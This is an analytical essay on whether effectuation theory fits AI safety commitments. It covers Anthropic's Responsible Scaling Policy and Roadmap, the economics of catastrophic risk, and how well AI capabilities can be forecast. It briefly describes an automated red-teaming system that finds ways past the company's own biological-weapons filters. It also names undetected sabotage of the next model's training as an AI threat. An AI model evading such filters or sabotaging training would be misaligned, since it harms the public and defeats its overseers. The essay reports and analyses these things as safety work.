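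Arend, Sarooghi and Burkemper (2015), in *Effectuation as Ineffectual?*, objected more broadly that the theory was underdeveloped, with too little testing and too little explanation of when and why effectuation should work. Defenders replied in the same journal that the critics were using standards meant for theories that link fixed causes to measured outcomes, whereas effectuation describes a process in which the goals change. This is a fair defense of the theory as a description, but the more its defenders rely on it, the less they can use the theory to claim that effectual companies perform better.

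Research on corporate projects shows more clearly when effectuation helps. In *Corporate effectuation*, Brettel, Mauer and colleagues (2012) adapted the theory to research and development (R&D) and compared effectual with conventional (causal) project management. The effectual approach was associated with success in highly innovative projects, while the causal approach did better in less innovative ones. Sarasvathy and colleagues note in their review that, in the highly innovative projects, teams open to unexpected findings produced better results, and affordable loss was associated with a more efficient process. A team making a slightly lighter version of an existing pump can plan most of the work, but a team trying an unfamiliar material may learn in the second month that its original goal was wrong.

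In a computer simulation, founders who used effectuation outperformed those who used causal reasoning (predictive planning) unless the causal founders could predict correctly more than 75 percent of the time. The exact figure depends on the simulation's assumptions, so it isn't a reliable cut-off for real decisions. The more useful finding is that effectuation also did better under ordinary risk, when the odds were known but prediction was still difficult.

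### Founders taught to test their predictions

Researchers struggle to separate cause from effect with surveys, but they can do so in a randomised trial by teaching a method to some people and not to others. The trials of effectuation itself are small or unfinished. *The Effectiveness of the Effectuation Approach on Opportunity Identification and Pursuit* describes a trial with 43 small-business owners in Uganda, which compared training in starting from available means with training in brainstorming. The results supported the means-based approach, but the trial concerned how well people found and pursued opportunities. Innovation Growth Lab's *Accelerating the development of entrepreneurial enterprise* outlines a series of trials involving the Darden School, but these are meant to compare ways of teaching effectuation rather than to test it against prediction.

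Researchers have much stronger evidence about a method that makes founders predict. Arnaldo Camuffo and colleagues describe the first trial in *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision-Making*. They ran it with 116 Italian start-ups, which they tracked for about a year. Every founder attended ten training sessions on getting market feedback and judging whether an idea was feasible. The treatment group also learned to work as a scientist would, by building a framework that predicted how their idea would perform and then testing it rigorously.

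If the cook had done this, she might have written down that office workers near her friends' building dislike their canteen, and that at least 20 of the first 100 she approached would therefore order lunch. She would also have decided in advance to drop or change the idea if fewer than 10 did. If she then got eight orders, she would know, for the price of a few lunches, that this was a bad result, whereas without the prediction she could have blamed the rain.

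The founders who learned the method performed better and were more likely to switch to a different idea. Camuffo and colleagues later pooled four such trials, with 759 firms in all, and found that the trained founders were also more likely to abandon their ideas. The trials therefore support both careful prediction and early stopping, because founders who have predicted what failure would look like can recognize it while they still have money left. But some founders may have given up on good ideas, since nobody can observe what the abandoned ones would have earned.

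This kind of stopping complements affordable loss. With a limit of $20,000, the cook stops when the money is gone, regardless of what she has learned, while the test might give her reason to stop after $500. She still needs the limit, because a founder can always think of another test worth running.

Collecting evidence does not seem to be enough without a theory to interpret it. In a field experiment with agribusiness owners in Tanzania, researchers taught one group to use evidence and another to use both theory and evidence. The second group had better economic results, perhaps because its members made changes that fitted together instead of adjusting one thing at a time.

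The method doesn't help everyone. *Making business model decisions like scientists* (Novelli and Spina, 2024) reports a trial with 261 entrepreneurs in Britain. Among firms with well-developed business models, trained firms outperformed the control group. *When do Entrepreneurs Benefit from Acting Like Scientists?* (Novelli and Spina, 2021) reports that less developed firms did worse than their control group in the short run, because the training led them to rethink the core of their strategy and left them more uncertain. This fits Sarasvathy's view that founders should start effectually and move towards causal reasoning as the company and its market become more predictable. The rethinking might also have helped these firms later.

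Defenders of effectuation can also reply that the control groups had not learned effectuation either. Those groups received general business training and otherwise made decisions as founders usually do. The trials therefore show that disciplined prediction beats ordinary practice, but they did not compare it with the habits of a founder who has started seven companies. Effectuation plays down prediction, but the expert who would try to sell his product before making it was running something close to a test. The main difference is that he had not written down the result he expected.

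### What a large research company can use

Frontier developers are much larger than start-ups, but large companies can reason effectually too. Perry and colleagues review a case study of CarMax, a used-car chain started by the American electronics retailer Circuit City. Effectual reasoning accounted for more than 60 percent of the coded passages about CarMax's first phase, then declined as the business took shape. Because the study covers one successful venture that people described afterwards, it shows only that such reasoning is possible in an established company. Brettel and colleagues studied research projects, which are closer to an AI developer's work. Their findings support using effectuation for the most novel work and planning for the rest.

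A developer could apply this when it builds safeguards. Suppose it wants a better filter for dangerous biology questions and nobody knows which design will work. It could give each of four designs two engineers and three months, and write down beforehand how many harmful requests a design must catch to get more time. The limit on staff and time comes from affordable loss, and the test comes from the trials with founders. If a team unexpectedly finds something useful, the developer can change the plan. Improving the access controls on a server involves far fewer unknowns, so an ordinary schedule would probably be enough.

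The company would have more trouble with the affordable-loss limit than a founder does. The cook knows what she can bear to lose because the money is hers. A manager at a large developer spends shareholders' money, and may lose more personally from cancelling a project than from letting it exceed the limit. The angel investors in Wiltbank and colleagues' study were also risking their own money. The evidence on affordable loss includes no test of whether a company would keep to a limit when one group sets it, another spends the money and a third wants the product released.

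The results also depend on how the researchers measured success. They usually used growth, revenue, investment returns or project efficiency, and they did not count harm to outsiders. An angel investor can lose money on most investments and still do well, because no investment can lose more than the investor put in and a few large successes can pay for the rest. The harm from an AI model that helps someone make a weapon has no such limit, and the developer's profits from other models would not undo it. Even the finding about efficiency could mislead a developer, because a team that skipped a slow safety test would finish sooner and spend less.

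## How well does effectual reasoning fit AI safety commitments?

Effectual reasoning fits AI safety commitments fairly well when a developer is choosing which safeguards to build next, but badly when it is deciding how much danger to accept. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good example of both, because it was mostly causal when it began in 2023 and moved towards effectuation in 2026.

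An if-then commitment is only partly effectual. Nobody has to predict when the dangerous model will arrive, but someone still has to name the dangerous ability in advance and predict which safeguard will contain it.

### Working backwards from acceptable risk

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy dangerous models unless its safeguards would keep risks "below acceptable levels". It started with this goal and worked back to the means, as the causal founder decides to open a restaurant and then looks for a location and a loan. It imagined what a future model might be able to do, worked out what would keep the risk acceptable, and required it.

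The requirements were grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 applied to the models of the time. ASL-3 was stricter and mainly concerned models that could help people with modest skills and resources make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) later explained that in the first policy it defined these two levels in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, hoping to fill them in when it knew more.

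Some of the predictions needed correcting within a year. Under the 2023 policy, a model that could copy itself and keep running without human help would have triggered stronger safeguards. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that by October 2024 the company no longer thought this ability called for ASL-3, at least at the level it first envisioned. Anthropic turned the threshold into a checkpoint for more testing and faster preparation.

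The first policy also required a safety buffer, so that tests would give a warning while the dangerous model was still a sixfold scale-up away. In its review of the first year, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer. It could not predict the buffer with confidence using its existing techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. The 2024 policy dropped the sixfold figure. In March 2025, the company also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below.

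In May 2025, the month it first put ASL-3 safeguards into use, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It reasoned that the weapons threat required many people to have an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft by an employee. The argument is plausible, but because of the timing, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company had learned something about the threat or had found the original standard too difficult.

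Working backwards produced results one level ahead. Anthropic built classifiers (models that screen what users ask and what the main model answers) to meet the ASL-3 standard, and found the full set of safeguards feasible at a reasonable cost. Planning was harder for the levels beyond, where safeguards might have to withstand the most capable states. RAND had judged its own highest security standard "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Brettel and colleagues found the same pattern in corporate research projects.

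### Starting from what the company can do

The February 2026 rewrite produced version 3.0. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as current when it updated its policy page on December 2.

The new policy centres on a table with four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one known types and the other new types. The third covers AI systems that could commit serious sabotage in places where people rely on them heavily, and the fourth covers systems that could automate the work of top research teams. For each threshold, Anthropic sets out what it plans to do regardless of other companies and what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk low. Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the overall danger from its models.

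Anthropic's own plans can be much less demanding than its recommendations for the industry. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon, and advise policymakers on detecting them. For the industry, it recommends that a developer be able to argue strongly that the model would not make even a well-funded team significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe with such a weapon. Making that argument would probably require security that could resist theft by most states. Anthropic has said that it cannot commit to this alone.

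Sarasvathy's founders ask "What can I do?" instead of "What should I do?", and Anthropic's policy now has separate answers to the two questions. According to Karnofsky, the drafters of the new goals asked who would have to help with each one, whether those people thought it was doable, and when the company might regret having promised it. A founder deciding what she could offer with her own resources and contacts would ask much the same questions.

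Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic has also changed its starting point for future safeguards. It used to start from a high standard that it could lower if rivals did not match it. It now starts from a lower standard and raises it if rivals do the same or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

The other effectual principles fit unevenly. Anthropic can make use of surprises more easily than before because it no longer lists the controls that future models will need, an approach it found "overly rigid". It now asks for a strong argument that the danger is contained, which could rely on safeguards nobody has invented yet. But this standard is vaguer, and the blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company promises a good argument and also decides what counts as one.

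The policy fits the crazy-quilt principle less well, because under that principle partners join by committing something of their own. Anthropic hopes that other developers will follow its example, but those developers have not committed anything to doing so.

Anthropic tries to change its surroundings instead of just predicting them, which is the pilot-in-the-plane principle. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay by its chief executive (Amodei, 2026), describes one method. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Amodei reports that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is the recollection of an interested party, but the method takes little effort and puts pressure on rivals without requiring a forecast of what they will do.

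Even the new policy depends on someone identifying dangers in advance. Williams and Freund noticed that version 3.0 left out radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as cyber operations, which the old policy had listed as a capability under assessment. Anthropic gave no reason for these omissions. By November 2026, AI models had found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities, but the table of thresholds still had no row for cyberattacks.

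One of the triggers now depends partly on prediction. The research threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if the company observes *or expects* AI progress at double its normal pace, plausibly because of automation. If models normally improve as much in a year as a ninefold scale-up would allow, double the pace means a year's improvement equal to that from an 81-fold scale-up. Anthropic redefined this threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and acknowledged that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

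In November 2026, Anthropic declared the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amended share prospectus in which Anthropic based this decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A developer that can satisfy a commitment's condition with a forecast is no longer relying on a trigger alone. This gives the developer more time to prepare but makes it depend on the forecast.

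### The Roadmap and its record

The most effectual part of the new policy is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of nonbinding goals that Anthropic intends to be "ambitious but achievable". The company grades its own progress in public and says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it cannot meet it. It hopes the goals will push it to make progress, as the ASL-3 requirements did.

Anthropic publishes a dated log of changes to the Roadmap and keeps old goals in an archive. This is the record up to the October 19 update:

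| Goal | Target date | Result by October 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how data-retention rules affect safeguards | April 1, 2026 | Finished March 29 |
| Start one to three unconventional security projects | April 1, 2026 | Two under way by April 2 |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | July 1, 2026 | Declared met on July 8 |
| First phase of a mock high-security research environment | May 15, moved to September 30, 2026 | "Broadly" achieved, with little work on physical security |
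| Prototype that checks which model produced an output | September 30, 2026 | Achieved |
| Systematic checks that Claude, Anthropic's model, follows its published constitution | October 1, 2026 | Partly achieved, then retired |
| Find ways past its own filters better than outside hackers can | January 1, 2027 | Achieved October 6 |
| Automated investigation of attacks that use its models | January 1, 2027 | Open |
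| Central records and AI monitoring of internal development | January 1, 2027 | Open |
| Broad improvement in security | July 1, 2027 | Open, with two areas added |
| Policy proposal on independent evaluators inside companies | December 15, 2026 | New |
| Policy proposal on the pace of AI development | January 15, 2027 | New |

The best-documented success is the search for ways past the filters. Anthropic had been paying outsiders to find them through a bug bounty, and it wanted an internal method that did at least as well. It built an automated system and tested it on eight of the bounty's biological weapons questions, against three generations of filter. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounty had taken weeks or months. In February, Anthropic had expressed only "moderate confidence" in this goal,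 but it finished almost three months early.

Anthropic changed its plan for the mock research environment ten days before the first deadline, postponing the work by four and a half months and moving the staff to broader security improvements. After early discussions, the company doubted that it could run on isolated networks within the next year or two, and it expected more benefit from the other work. An effectual founder would probably have done the same. The project went ahead later, and the engineers built test environments to measure how much such strict security would reduce productivity.

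The goal on Claude's constitution (a document describing how the model should behave) went less well. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the company had moderate confidence that it could keep the public constitution up to date and check training data against it. It had high confidence in its planned assessments of the model's behaviour, except for the parts that involved interpretability (examining a model's inner workings), where it had moderate confidence. Interpretability did become an important part of the assessments, but the company tested them on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than it had intended. It also checked a sample of training data for conflicts with the constitution, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped running the check routinely. That decision was reasonable, although a sample might miss a rare problem.

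Of the seven goals that had ended by October 19, Anthropic judged that it had at least broadly achieved six. But it chose goals it thought it could reach, so a high success rate is partly to be expected. It had been "highly confident" of the two due on April 1, and neither writing a report nor starting a project makes a model safer by itself. Anthropic also graded its own results. The filter goal is the most convincing because the company had said in February how it would measure success.

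Anthropic moved towards effectuation, but its Roadmap has dates, so it also took on a plan based on forecasts. In October, it thought AI might automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and it expected to have met most of its goals by then. When it declared the research threshold met on November 10, two of the relevant goals were still seven weeks from their deadlines. This shows how little slack the schedule had, though not that the safeguards were late, because the decision concerned future models.

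A more basic problem is that achievable goals may not be enough. The cook can set out to deliver lunches and end up as a motivational speaker without leaving anyone worse off. An AI developer can also let its plans change, but the safeguards needed to contain a dangerous model depend on the model and its attackers, not on what the company finds feasible. If states can steal the weights, meeting every goal on the company's list does not help. The policy's industry column at least records the gap between what the company finds feasible and what is needed.

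### A limit on what safety may cost the company

A developer could use affordable loss to decide how much money and staff time to spend on safety, and how much delay to accept. This resembles Karnofsky's aim of getting the most risk reduction per unit of business pain. He holds this aim because he worries that very burdensome measures with small benefits will use up safety staff's time and provoke a backlash, not because he values business success for its own sake.

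The two ideas differ slightly, because Karnofsky's aim is a way to rank safeguards, while affordable loss sets a cut-off. A developer could combine them. For example, it could decide to accept a three-month delay and give up the work of a tenth of its engineers, then use that time and labour on whichever safeguards reduce risk the most. It would not need to know when a dangerous capability will arrive. It could also try a few long shots, such as the mock research environment, since it would know the most it could lose on each.

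Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. This suggests that the company is willing to accept some loss, but doesn't show how much. Williams and Freund proposed that Anthropic commit to a minimum of staff or investment for its Roadmap goals. The public would learn more from a minimum than from a maximum, because a company can stay under a maximum by spending nothing.

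If the cook limits her losses by spending too little on her trial, she bears the consequences herself, since she may miss a good business. But if she decides that she can afford only $500 for refrigeration, her customers bear much of the remaining risk. Similarly, when an AI developer limits its safety spending, other people bear much of the risk that remains.

### A limit on the harm a model may cause

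A developer can also use affordable loss to limit the harm a release could do to everyone else. It would take only steps whose worst result society could bear, and would prefer steps it can undo. For example, it might give a new model to a small group of trusted users, watch how they use it, and then widen access or withdraw the model. The cook similarly tries her food on one office before signing a lease.

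Anthropic's recent behaviour somewhat resembles effectual reasoning. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic can end a pause at any time, but it cannot always undo a release.

Staged release limits harm that grows with the number of users. If a model gives bad financial advice, a thousand users will lose much less than a hundred million. Staged release is less useful when one person could use the model to make a biological weapon. A thousand vetted users are far less likely to include a terrorist, but if they do, the resulting epidemic could be just as large. The worst case becomes less likely but no smaller, and affordable loss depends on the size of the worst case.

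Taken literally, the rule would then forbid the release, because someone can nearly always imagine a catastrophe. To avoid forbidding every release, the developer has to estimate probabilities and decide which catastrophes are too unlikely to count. The cook could avoid estimating probabilities because the most she could lose was the price of some ingredients.

A developer also has to notice a problem before it can reverse a step. In Version 3.4, irreversible sabotage by an AI system generally means sabotage that nobody notices, such as interfering with the training of the next model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, accordingly makes separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats from models used inside the company. Other steps are irreversible even when everyone notices. For example, a developer cannot retrieve stolen weights or make a user forget the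 instructions for a pathogen.

### Whose loss is it?

The main objection to using affordable loss here is that a catastrophe caused by an AI model would fall mostly on people who never agreed to the risk, had no part in setting the limit and cannot leave. Founders, by contrast, stake what is theirs. The cook and her partners each set their own limit and can leave when they reach it.

A company also cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a developer worth 500, in arbitrary units, is considering a release with a 1 percent chance of causing harm of 10,000. Society's expected loss is 0.01 × 10,000, or 100. The company would lose at most 500 even if the courts took everything, so its expected loss is 0.01 × 500, or 5. If the possible harm were a hundred times greater, society's expected loss would rise to 10,000, but the company's would still be 5.

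A safeguard that cost 20 and removed the whole risk would be well worth it for society, but the shareholders would lose money on it because it would save them only 5. Someone who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause has too little reason to prevent it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 article by Steven Shavell.

The affordable-loss rule does not close this gap, because its result depends on whose loss the developer counts. Under the rule, the developer ignores the 1 percent chance of harm and considers only the worst case, which for the company is a loss of 500. A shareholder who has put a small part of their savings into the company can afford to lose all of it, so the release could pass the test for every shareholder. But if the developer counts society's loss, and society can bear no more than 1,000, the same release fails, even if the chance of harm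 is one in a million.

A limit on safety spending can go wrong in a similar way. Imagine that the company will spend no more than 30 on safety, and can choose from these measures:

| Safeguard | Cost to the company | Cut in the chance of harm | Expected saving to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | 10 | 1% to 0.5% | 50 |
| Security | 15 | 0.5% to 0.2% | 30 |
| Monitoring | 18 | 0.2% to zero | 20 |

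The company first buys the measures that reduce risk the most for the money, which are the filters and the security, for 25. It stops there because monitoring costs another 18 and would bring the total to 43. Monitoring would have saved society 20, and society bears the remaining risk.

The people who run AI companies and their families would also suffer in a pandemic, and many of them care about strangers, so the company's real stake is larger than 5. But someone who stands to become very rich from a release still bears only a tiny share of the harm. A policy that depends on that person's concern for others relies on conscience rather than affordable loss.

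Other businesses have this problem too. The cook might not be able to compensate forty poisoned office workers, and we don't let cooks decide for themselves how much risk of poisoning is acceptable. Governments set hygiene rules and send inspectors, and insurers provide money for claims. Insurance would be harder to arrange for AI catastrophes, because a loss of 10,000 could bankrupt the insurer as well.

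### Irreversible loss and extreme risks

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that it can be worth delaying an irreversible step, even one with a positive expected value, if waiting will bring better information.

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, which it could never take back. The model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Publishing now would gain 40 if it is safe and lose 30 if it is dangerous, for an expected value of 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 30, or 5. If the developer waits a year, it will learn which is true, but the benefit will fall to 30. It would then publish only if the model is safe, so waiting has a higher expected value of 0.5 × 30, or 15.

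Now suppose the developer can offer the model through its own servers and withdraw it at the first sign of trouble, so that the loss in the bad case is only 5. Releasing at once is then worth 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 5, or 17.5, which is more than waiting is worth. This is a good argument for small reversible steps, but it relies on the same kind of forecast as the real options analysis of the cook's trial. The developer needs the probabilities, and has to be right that it would notice trouble in time to withdraw the model.

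The safe minimum standard needs less prediction. The economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed it in 1952 for natural resources, including endangered species. Under it, society keeps enough of a species alive for it to survive, without first estimating what the species will be worth. In 1978 Richard Bishop added an exception for cases where the cost is unacceptably large.

The safe minimum standard is probably the closest thing in public policy to affordable loss applied to harm. Both start with a loss to avoid and don't require an estimate of expected return. The standard also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to risk the irreversible step. In the example above, a safeguard costing 20 is clearly worth having if it prevents a loss of 10,000, but giving up AI might cost so much that society would refuse.

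Anthropic's policy before 2026 similarly set a standard that the company would keep, with an escape clause for extreme circumstances. But Bishop meant society to decide when the cost of caution had become unacceptable, whereas an AI company decides for itself and pays much of that cost.

Writing about climate change in 2009, Martin Weitzman argued that we have too little experience of the worst outcomes to rule them out, and that their probability may fall only slowly as they get worse. Suppose society faces not only the 1 percent chance of losing 10,000 but also a 0.1 percent chance of losing 100,000, a 0.01 percent chance of losing 1,000,000, and so on. Each possibility adds another 100 to society's expected loss, which therefore grows without limit. The company loses 500 in every case, so its expected loss stays below 6.

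Weitzman's own model was about wellbeing and assumed that each further loss hurts more as people become poorer. Under its assumptions, society should be willing to pay an unlimited amount to avoid the risk unless the analyst limits how bad the worst outcome can be. Weitzman concluded that a cost-benefit analysis of such a risk depends heavily on how the analyst treats outcomes we know almost nothing about, not that society should actually spend everything.

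William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the result requires special assumptions about how slowly the probabilities fall and how much people dislike extreme losses. Even so, Weitzman's argument gives a reason to distrust an AI developer's single estimate of expected harm. Sarasvathy's entrepreneurs also distrusted forecasts, and they responded by making sure they could survive the worst case. For a society facing the loss of most of its people, no comparable limit on losses would be bearable.

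### What holding back costs

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a father who died of a disease that medicine learned to cure only a few years later. If AI can speed up such cures, some people will die because a developer waited, and they did not agree to the delay any more than others agreed to the risk. Consent alone therefore cannot settle whether to wait. The two cases differ in the size of the possible loss. A year's delay loses roughly a year's benefits, which is terrible for the people who needed them, but the rest of humanity can still have the cures afterwards.

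That comparison assumes that delay carries no catastrophic risks. Amodei disputes this, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that AI will be among the best defences against careless or malicious uses of AI. If waiting also carries a small chance of an enormous loss, Weitzman's argument applies to both choices, and we cannot use it to decide between them.

A rival may also proceed while a careful developer waits. Suppose the careful developer's model has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A less careful rival's model has a 1 percent chance if the two companies share the market, but 2 percent if the rival has all of it. With both models on sale, the total risk is about 2 percent. If the careful developer withdraws, it loses its income and influence without meaningfully lowering the total risk.

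But if the rival's risk stays at 1 percent however many customers it has, withdrawing halves the total risk and reduces society's expected loss by 100. If the rival would slow down as well, the benefit is larger. The reply about rivals is therefore only as reliable as a prediction of what they will do, and effectual founders try to avoid needing such predictions. Version 3.4 describes a situation in which careful developers pause and careless ones set the pace. Anthropic concedes there that this situation "has not yet arisen", though it looks likely enough to prepare for.

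The reply is also a stronger argument against stopping than against slowing down. Amodei calls a halt or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", yet he argues for a slower pace in the same essay. The news site Axios reported that the essay also disclosed a training delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A short delay is itself a small, reversible step, and a company can decide in advance how much of its lead it is willing to lose.

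An AI developer cannot decide for other people how much harm they can bear. Anthropic comes close to accepting this in its policy, where it expects that its industry recommendations are best applied by having third parties determine which developers must show that their systems are safe, and whether they have done so. Amodei's proposals for legislation would move in that direction, with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and limits on the speed of AI development.

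## How well can developers forecast capabilities and the time safeguards take?

Forecasts of AI progress have been more useful for its general direction than for dates. Forecasters have underestimated progress more often than they have overestimated it, and nobody can predict to within a few months when a model will acquire a particular dangerous ability. Developers know even less about how long an unfamiliar safeguard will take to build. But a rough forecast can be enough, because a developer with a slow safeguard to build mainly needs to know whether to start now.

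There is a good case for predictive planning in AI because progress depends partly on things that change gradually. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of forecasting methods, finds real predictive value in trends in computing power, investment, and scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it. A developer also knows things that outsiders don't, such as how many chips it has ordered and how its unreleased models perform, which can give it earlier warning of new capabilities.

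### Extending a trend

The best-known trend in AI is METR's time horizon, which measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR estimates how long a skilled person needs for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and has the model try each task six times. It then fits a curve on which the model's chance of success falls as the human time rises:

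p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and b sets how steeply the curve falls. The 50 percent time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model should succeed at 67 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks. Its 80 percent horizon would be 30 minutes.

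METR originally found that the longest horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. After revising its set of tasks in January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 89 days for models released since 2024.

A developer can turn this into a forecast by assuming the doubling will continue. Suppose its best model has a horizon of five hours, and it worries about models with a horizon of 160 hours, roughly a month of full-time work. That is 32 times as long, or five doublings. If each doubling takes seven months, all five will take 35 months, and a developer with a safeguard that takes 18 months to build could wait more than a year before starting. If each takes 89 days, all five will take about 15 months, and the developer is already about three months late.

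The choice of period therefore matters a great deal, while other choices matter less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks really take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less reliable, since a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 89 days per doubling, an error of that size would shift the forecast date by about three and a half months.

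Some doublings may also be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who fitted a trend to the easier range would predict later progress too early.

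People who use the trend have made mistakes in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, which OpenAI released that month, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra made the opposite mistake and forecast too little progress. The best measured model then had a time horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra forecast 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours, because progress might have sped up. In February a new model reached about 12 hours. By March, Cotra thought 24 hours was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours instead (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities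 (again)*).

Perhaps nobody can check that guess properly. The estimate of 12 hours had a wide 95 percent confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of METR's tasks. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in November that capabilities relevant to AI research were "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure".

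The trend also describes tidy tasks with clear goals, and real work is messier. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated horizons with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A safety threshold usually concerns what a model can do in the world, so a developer that relied on the trend alone might expect the danger earlier than it arrives. That error does less harm than expecting the danger too late, if the only result is that security is ready ahead of time.

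### Surveys and tournaments

Surveys of AI researchers look much further ahead. According to Sarma and colleagues, the latest large survey gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, down from 2060 in the survey a year earlier. Framing the question differently can also move the answer by 10 to 15 years. A developer can learn from the shift toward earlier dates, but can't use such a forecast to schedule an 18-month project.

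Forecasting tournaments ask narrower questions, so we can compare the answers with what happened. One in 2022 brought together 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, scored the 38 questions that had been settled. They included four AI benchmarks, and this is how likely the participants had thought the results that actually occurred:

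| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four results could be due to chance, and they are not independent, since faster progress in general would have raised all of them. But *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasters in contests the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran in 2021 and 2023 also underestimated progress. When FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, came out in November 2024, the best model solved 2 percent of them. Within months, another model solved 25 percent.

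The tournament's participants were too optimistic about at least one technology, hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Superforecasters' median forecast for its cost in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram and experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but even it did not clearly beat the rule. The rule had an advantage because many questions concerned things that change slowly. Even so, a developer would do well to start from the trend and depart from it only with good evidence.

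### How far informed people still differ

Forecasters still disagree despite having more evidence. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his forecast.

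Two weeks later, in a debate Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil estimated about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029.

Patel and Erdil were predicting somewhat different things, since AI could match every expert years before companies automate every job. But Sarma and colleagues find that different definitions explain only part of such disagreements. People with similar training in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

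Much of the dispute is about whether AI is already speeding up its own development. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The lab's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google DeepMind attributed the above-trend score of its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment. But the next month Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

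METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential company information. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), it found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (the range was roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. Outsiders can't easily check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also acknowledged that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

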